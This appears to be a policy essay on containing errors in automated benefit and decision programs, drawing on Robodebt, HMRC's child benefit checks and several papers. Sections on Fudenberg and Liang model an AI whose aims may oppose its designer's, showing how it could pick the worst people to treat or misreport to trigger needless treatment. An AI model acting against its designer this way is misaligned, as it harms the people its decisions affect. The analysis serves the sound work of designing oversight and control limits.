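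The two sets of rules for officials treated ignorance differently. A corruption finding required dishonesty or a breach of public trust, so an official who never asked whether the scheme was lawful was safer than one who asked and then lied. The code of conduct also required care and diligence. The Australian Public Service Commission found that Campbell had broken it by failing to make sure her department sought legal advice and by not responding properly to public criticism. Its head, Gordon de Brouwer, said that "but I wasn't told" was not a good enough excuse, and criticised officials who wrote "we need to discuss" in emails so they could later deny knowing something.

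Under Campbell's successor, Renée Leon, the department finally obtained the advice from the government's top legal adviser that led it to stop averaging. The inquiry counted 13 breaches by Leon and 12 by Campbell. Leon's breaches were for misrepresenting the legal position to the Ombudsman and for acting too slowly, not for seeking advice. The totals also do not measure how serious each breach was. Even so, an official who inherits a doubtful program might conclude that investigating it is riskier than leaving it alone.

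US aviation regulators encourage pilots to admit mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A benefits agency could similarly protect staff who promptly report a fault, while still punishing those who conceal one or ignore clear warnings.

Managers would then have to expect more reported errors. In a 1996 study of eight hospital wards, Amy Edmondson found that better-led teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to talk about mistakes, not that they made more of them. The study was small, but it is a good reason not to rank offices by the number of errors they report, since an office may report none because its staff are afraid to.

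## Limits that contain an error before it is found

Staff can report only the faults they know about. Until a fault is found, the harm it does depends on limits the organisation set before the program started.

### Delegating to an AI with unknown aims

In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who must decide which people to treat and can leave the choice to an AI. The AI has either the same objective as the designer or exactly the opposite one, and the designer cannot tell which. "Treatment" can be any risky action, such as granting a loan. The designer gains 1 for treating someone who benefits, loses 1 for treating someone who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving someone untreated. People fall into groups, such as age groups, and the designer knows what share of each group would benefit.

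The designer can limit the AI either by fixing how many people in each group receive treatment, so that the AI chooses only which people, or by restricting what the AI knows about them.

Suppose the designer fixes how many people the AI treats but gives it unrestricted information. In a group of 100 people, treatment would benefit 50 and harm the other 50 equally. Without the AI, treating everyone is no better than treating nobody. If the AI picks 50 people to treat, it will pick those who would benefit if it shares the designer's aim, and those who would be harmed if it has the opposite aim.

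In another group of 100, 90 would benefit, so treating everyone gives 90 − 10, or 80. If the AI picks 90 people, the best result is 90. In the worst case, it treats all ten people who don't benefit and leaves out ten who would, which gives 80 − 10, or 70. Per person, the results are:

| Share who would benefit | Without the AI | AI shares the aim | AI has the opposite aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
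| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In each group, the designer can gain as much as it can lose. If the AI picks only ten people in the first group, both amounts shrink to 0.1 per person. Limiting how many people the AI picks therefore reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally. A designer who gives the worst case more weight than the best case should not use the AI in either group.

### Why it helps to restrict the inputs

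The designer can get better terms by controlling what information the AI can get. In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, four ninths of a group would benefit, or 40 people in a group of 90. With unrestricted information, an AI that picks 40 people could produce a gain of 40 or a loss of 40.

Suppose the designer instead supplies information that can identify people who are certain to benefit, but not people whose chance is below one third, and lets the AI pick only 15 people. At best, all 15 benefit, for a gain of 15. At worst, five benefit and ten do not, for a loss of 5. The designer has given up more than half of the possible gain, but the most they can gain is now three times the most they can lose.

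If the designer weights the worst case at 5/8 and the best case at 3/8, unrestricted reliance is worth 40 × 3/8 − 40 × 5/8, or −10. Restricted reliance is worth 15 × 3/8 − 5 × 5/8, or 2.5, which is better than not using the AI.

The restriction is deliberately one-sided because an AI with the right aim needs to find people whom treatment will certainly help, while one with the opposite aim does most damage by finding people whom treatment will certainly not help. Without the AI, the designer would treat everyone in a group where most people benefit, so the AI's task there is to find the exceptions. The designer should then allow information that identifies people whom treatment clearly won't help and restrict information that identifies people whom it clearly will.

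This protection is weak in groups where treatment rarely helps. If only 10 per cent of people benefit, even an AI that knows nothing about individuals will treat nine people needlessly for each one it helps. If nearly half benefit, a blind choice roughly breaks even, so an AI with the opposite aim can do little harm once the designer restricts its information tightly. Fudenberg and Liang's formulas imply these upper limits for the three age groups in another of their examples:

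| Age | Share who would benefit | Most the designer can gain per unit of possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 9 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 2.5 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 1.25 |

A designer who minds a loss twice as much as a gain would use the AI for the two younger groups, while one who minds it five times as much would use it only for the youngest. The share must be closer to one half for a more cautious designer. The designer can approach the limits in the table only by letting the AI change the outcome for very few people, so a very cautious designer also gains very little.

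### What the model assumes

In the model, the AI knows exactly how its information relates to the benefit of treatment, and it either fully shares the designer's aim or fully opposes it. The designer knows the true share of each group that benefits, can enforce the number of treatments, and decides once, without learning from results. In the best case, the information is as useful as the designer's restrictions allow, and in the worst case, it is as easy as possible to misuse. Fudenberg and Liang also consider unequal gains and losses, which move the critical share away from one half.

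Few real faults are deliberately harmful like this, and Robodebt's formula was not designed to harm anyone. The limits also contain ordinary mistakes, because a program with such a mistake cannot do more harm under them than one designed to select the worst possible people every time.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the designer can choose exactly how revealing the information is. Withholding a claimant's nationality, for example, achieves little if other inputs largely reveal it. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to work out from real data how revealing the information is.

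### Starting small

An agency that cannot measure what its inputs reveal can still limit how many people a new program affects at first. In a staged rollout, it expands the program only after checking the results of a small first stage.

HMRC's child benefit checks show how small that stage could be. In the pilot, 54 per cent of the matches that HMRC investigated were ineligible, compared with 38 per cent in the rollout. Suppose HMRC had chosen 200 of the first rollout cases at random and checked them all fully. At the pilot's rate, it would have expected 108 ineligible cases, with a standard error of

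√(200 × 0.54 × 0.46) ≈ 7

At the rollout's rate, it would have found about 76. The shortfall of 32 is about 4.5 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 100,000 samples. HMRC would have known that the program was no longer working as it had in the pilot, though not why.

The National Audit Office warns that the two percentages are not fully comparable, and some of the fall may be due to HMRC's easier checks during the rollout. If the true share had fallen only to 45 per cent, the gap in the same sample would still have been about 2.5 standard errors.

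The test needed only 200 enquiries, and HMRC opened about 2,000 before it scaled up in mid-September. But it lacked results, because families had a month to reply. Ineligible cases took longest, and HMRC had settled only 10 per cent of them by the end of December. Even if staff had worked on the 200 cases first, the test might have taken until well into the autumn.

Nearly all the families in the cases HMRC closed first were eligible, so it could not have saved time by looking only at those cases. An agency has to follow the whole sample, including people who reply late or not at all.

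Waiting would probably not have cost very much in this case. At its early pace of about 285 enquiries a week, HMRC would have opened about 4,000 by the end of October instead of 23,794. At the rollout's rates, about 11,700 eligible families would have kept their payments, while about 7,500 ineligible families would have kept theirs for longer. An average family receives roughly £40 a week, so a ten-week delay would have cost about £3 million, some of which HMRC could have tried to recover. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million.

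A sample of 200 can also miss a fault that affects a small group. This sample would have included only about seven people from Northern Ireland, so HMRC would have needed a separate sample there.

A pilot tests only the process it used. After its pilot, HMRC moved a check and lengthened a letter. It did not tell the government board that approved the data sharing, because the rules did not require it to. The board now asks departments to declare such changes once a year, which could easily be too slow, since HMRC's first rollout lasted only three months. A safer rule would require a program to return to a small scale whenever its process changes materially.

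### A ceiling on unchecked cases

When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it capped new enquiries at 50 a week, and a separate team reviewed how staff handled every case. HMRC raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. At that rate, it would have opened fewer than 2,000 enquiries by 27 July. Its letter to the Treasury Committee gives a total of almost 4,100, so it must have raised the cap again well before it had most of the results.

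A weekly cap lets unchecked cases accumulate when results are slow. An agency can instead cap the number of open cases, so that once it reaches the cap, it must finish a case before starting another. HMRC had 1,755 enquiries open in the week of 8 September 2025 and 21,769 six weeks later. A cap of 2,000 open cases would have stopped the expansion in mid-September, before anyone at HMRC knew of the fault. However, a cap on open cases creates a queue and gives staff a reason to close cases carelessly to make room.

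A cap also has to apply to what the program does, since limiting its information may not be enough. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), an earlier version with a different model, gives an example in which the designer treats any set of people if the AI reports that at least half of them would benefit, without fixing the number of treatments. The AI's reports must match the known population average, and its only information separates 1 per cent of people from the other 99 per cent.

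If 25 per cent of people need treatment, the AI can cause needless treatment for at most the 1 per cent. It cannot claim that half of the other 99 per cent need treatment, because that would contradict the 25 per cent average. But if 50 per cent of people need treatment, it can claim that slightly more than half of the 99 per cent do, and the designer will treat all of them. Fixing the number of treatments in advance prevents this.

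Losses under separate caps can also add up. If ten trading programs each have a limit of £1 million but use the same model, one fault can put £10 million at risk. The firm therefore also needs a limit on the total, enforced by software outside the trading programs.

### Audits by lottery

A cap can keep a fault hidden for longer, because fewer people suffer from it and complain. The agency then has to look for errors itself by checking a random sample of decisions, including approvals and refusals that nobody appealed.

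Suppose a program makes 20,000 decisions a week and auditors check some of them. A fault affects one decision in 1,000, or 20 people a week.

| Decisions checked per week | Chance of finding an affected case each week | Average weeks until the first one | People affected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 210 |
| 500 | 39% | 2.5 | 51 |

If each check costs £50, the larger sample costs an extra £20,000 a week, whether or not there is a fault. That may be worth it if the program can wrongly evict people, but probably not if it sometimes sends a letter twice. The small sample is enough for a more common fault. A fault that affects 5 per cent of decisions would appear in the first 100 checks more than 99 per cent of the time.

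Auditors also need a way to find out what the correct decision was. To learn whether a lending program wrongly refuses people, the lender has to approve a random sample of the applicants it would refuse and accept the extra bad debts. In a benefits audit, claimants may have to find payslips so that auditors can check the program's decisions. The agency can reduce this work for claimants by searching its own records first, and it should keep paying them while it checks.

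### Time to object

An agency can also delay the effect of a decision so that people have time to object. Since March 2026, HMRC has given families at least a month to reply before it suspends their payments, and another month before it makes a final decision.

Of every 100 families in the first rollout, about 38 were ineligible and 59 were eligible. If HMRC had paid child benefit for another month, the eligible families would have had that month to prove their case before losing any money. The extra payments to the ineligible families would have cost about £6,500 in total, which HMRC could have tried to recover.

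HMRC had a reason for suspending payments at once. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, HMRC noted in an internal report that suspension had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". It probably did, and cases may have closed slowly in 2026 partly because HMRC had stopped suspending payments at once. But phone calls and text messages can also prompt people, and HMRC used both when it restarted.

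A delay does not help people who never see the notice, as happened to many claimants in Michigan. It is also unsuitable when people need a quick decision. If someone applies for emergency food aid, an agency can pay first and check afterwards, because it can recover a wrong payment more easily than it can make up for a week without food.

### Rules that stop the program

A stopping rule specifies in advance which results will halt a program. It works like a stock market's circuit breaker, but responds to checked decisions instead of prices. In the HMRC example, the rule could halt the program if fewer than 94 of the 200 sampled cases were ineligible, about two standard errors below the expected 108. This would halt a sound program about once in 50 tests, and would miss a fall in the ineligible share to 38 per cent about once in 200.

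Agreeing the number beforehand matters because managers may keep trusting a forecast after the evidence contradicts it. The internal report quoted by The Detail still put the expected share of ineligible HMRC cases at about 64 per cent, but the eventual figure was about 39 per cent. Under the rule, missing results should also count as a reason not to expand. Otherwise, a program with slow results could keep growing because it had not yet failed a test.

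In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, Karanicolas (2024) warns that risk assessments deal better with predictable, measurable harms than with unknown ones. He says agencies should consider worst cases even when they seem unlikely, and be willing to retire systems that perform badly. A stopping rule helps with unknown faults because nobody has to guess the cause in advance. HMRC's sample, for example, would have shown the same fall whether the cause was a missing check or bad travel data.

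Stopping can also do harm. If a false alarm halts benefit payments, it may hurt more people than the suspected fault would have. The agency needs a fallback, such as continuing to pay existing claimants their last confirmed amount while staff handle new claims. A rule also detects only what it measures. The share of investigated families who are ineligible does not show how many ineligible families the program never selected.

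### Holding doubtful cases

Software can also hold individual decisions it rates as doubtful until a person reviews them. In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) tested his own system, which uses a language model to do this. The system works through a case in separate steps, such as gathering evidence, checking it against rules and challenging the draft answer. It then either lets the decision go ahead, with occasional spot checks, or holds it for a person.

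Seck tested his system on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment, and compared it with two simpler ways of prompting a language model. He counted "silent errors", meaning wrong decisions that would take effect without any signal that a person should review them. He reports none for his system, five for one of the simpler methods and six for the other.

The result is much weaker than it sounds. The other two methods could not flag cases, so all their errors were silent by definition. According to Seck's table of cases, his system held seven of the 11 appeals, including both that it got wrong. Holding seven at random would have caught both errors 38 per cent of the time. The four decisions it released were all correct, but so small a sample is compatible with a true error rate of up to 53 per cent.

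Seck's totals are also wrong. He says the three systems decided 10, 6 and 5 appeals correctly, but the individual results in his table add up to 9, 5 and 4. He chose the cases to expose the kinds of failure his system was meant to prevent, and acknowledges that 11 cases in one field are too few to estimate accuracy reliably.

Counting silent errors is still a good idea, because an ordinary accuracy figure treats a mistake that a person will review the same as one that takes effect immediately. A fair test would use hundreds of cases chosen by someone else and compare systems that hold the same share of them for review. It should also measure how long each system takes and how much work it leaves for people. Seck's system took roughly five to eight minutes per appeal and still left most of the cases for people to decide, while the others took less than a minute and a half per appeal.

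Putting doubtful cases on hold cannot contain an error if the cases it affects don't look doubtful. Nothing in Robodebt's income averaging, for example, would have marked a false debt as uncertain.

### Decisions that no cap makes safe

Most of these limits work by keeping the number of wrong decisions small, so they fail when a single wrong decision would be a disaster. For example, an order to launch a nuclear weapon cannot be tried on a small scale first or reversed after an audit.

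Restricting what an AI knows doesn't help much in such cases either. Suppose a risky action has a 40 per cent chance of success. If the loss from failure equals the gain from success, the designer can gain up to 5 for each unit of possible loss, according to Fudenberg and Liang's formulas. If the loss is 99 times the gain, even the tightest useful restriction leaves about 59 at risk for every 1 the designer could gain.

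Caps can also fail gradually. If managers double a cap after every quarter without a known error, it will be more than 1,000 times as high after two and a half years, although a rare fault may not have had time to appear. If hundreds of organisations use the same model, each can stay within its own cap while together they make the same mistake about a large part of the population. Only a regulator who can see all of them could limit the total.

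An organisation can delegate the decisions whose errors it can contain and keep the others with people. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that it can be rational to delegate particular kinds of problem to an AI whose values match ours only moderately well, if the AI is sufficiently more accurate than people or can do things they cannot. Delegating every kind of problem requires a near-perfect match in values.

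Keeping these decisions with people can be safer even if people don't make fewer mistakes than AI systems, because an organisation can require several people to agree, and they are less likely to share a fault than copies of one model. If two officials each wrongly approve an action once in 100 times, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly approve it only once in 10,000 times. That advantage largely disappears if both rely on the same AI's advice, so each official needs independent evidence.

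In an emergency, waiting for two officials to approve an action could cause a disaster. An organisation can handle this by automating only the safer action. For example, a nuclear reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down without human approval, but people decide when to restart it.
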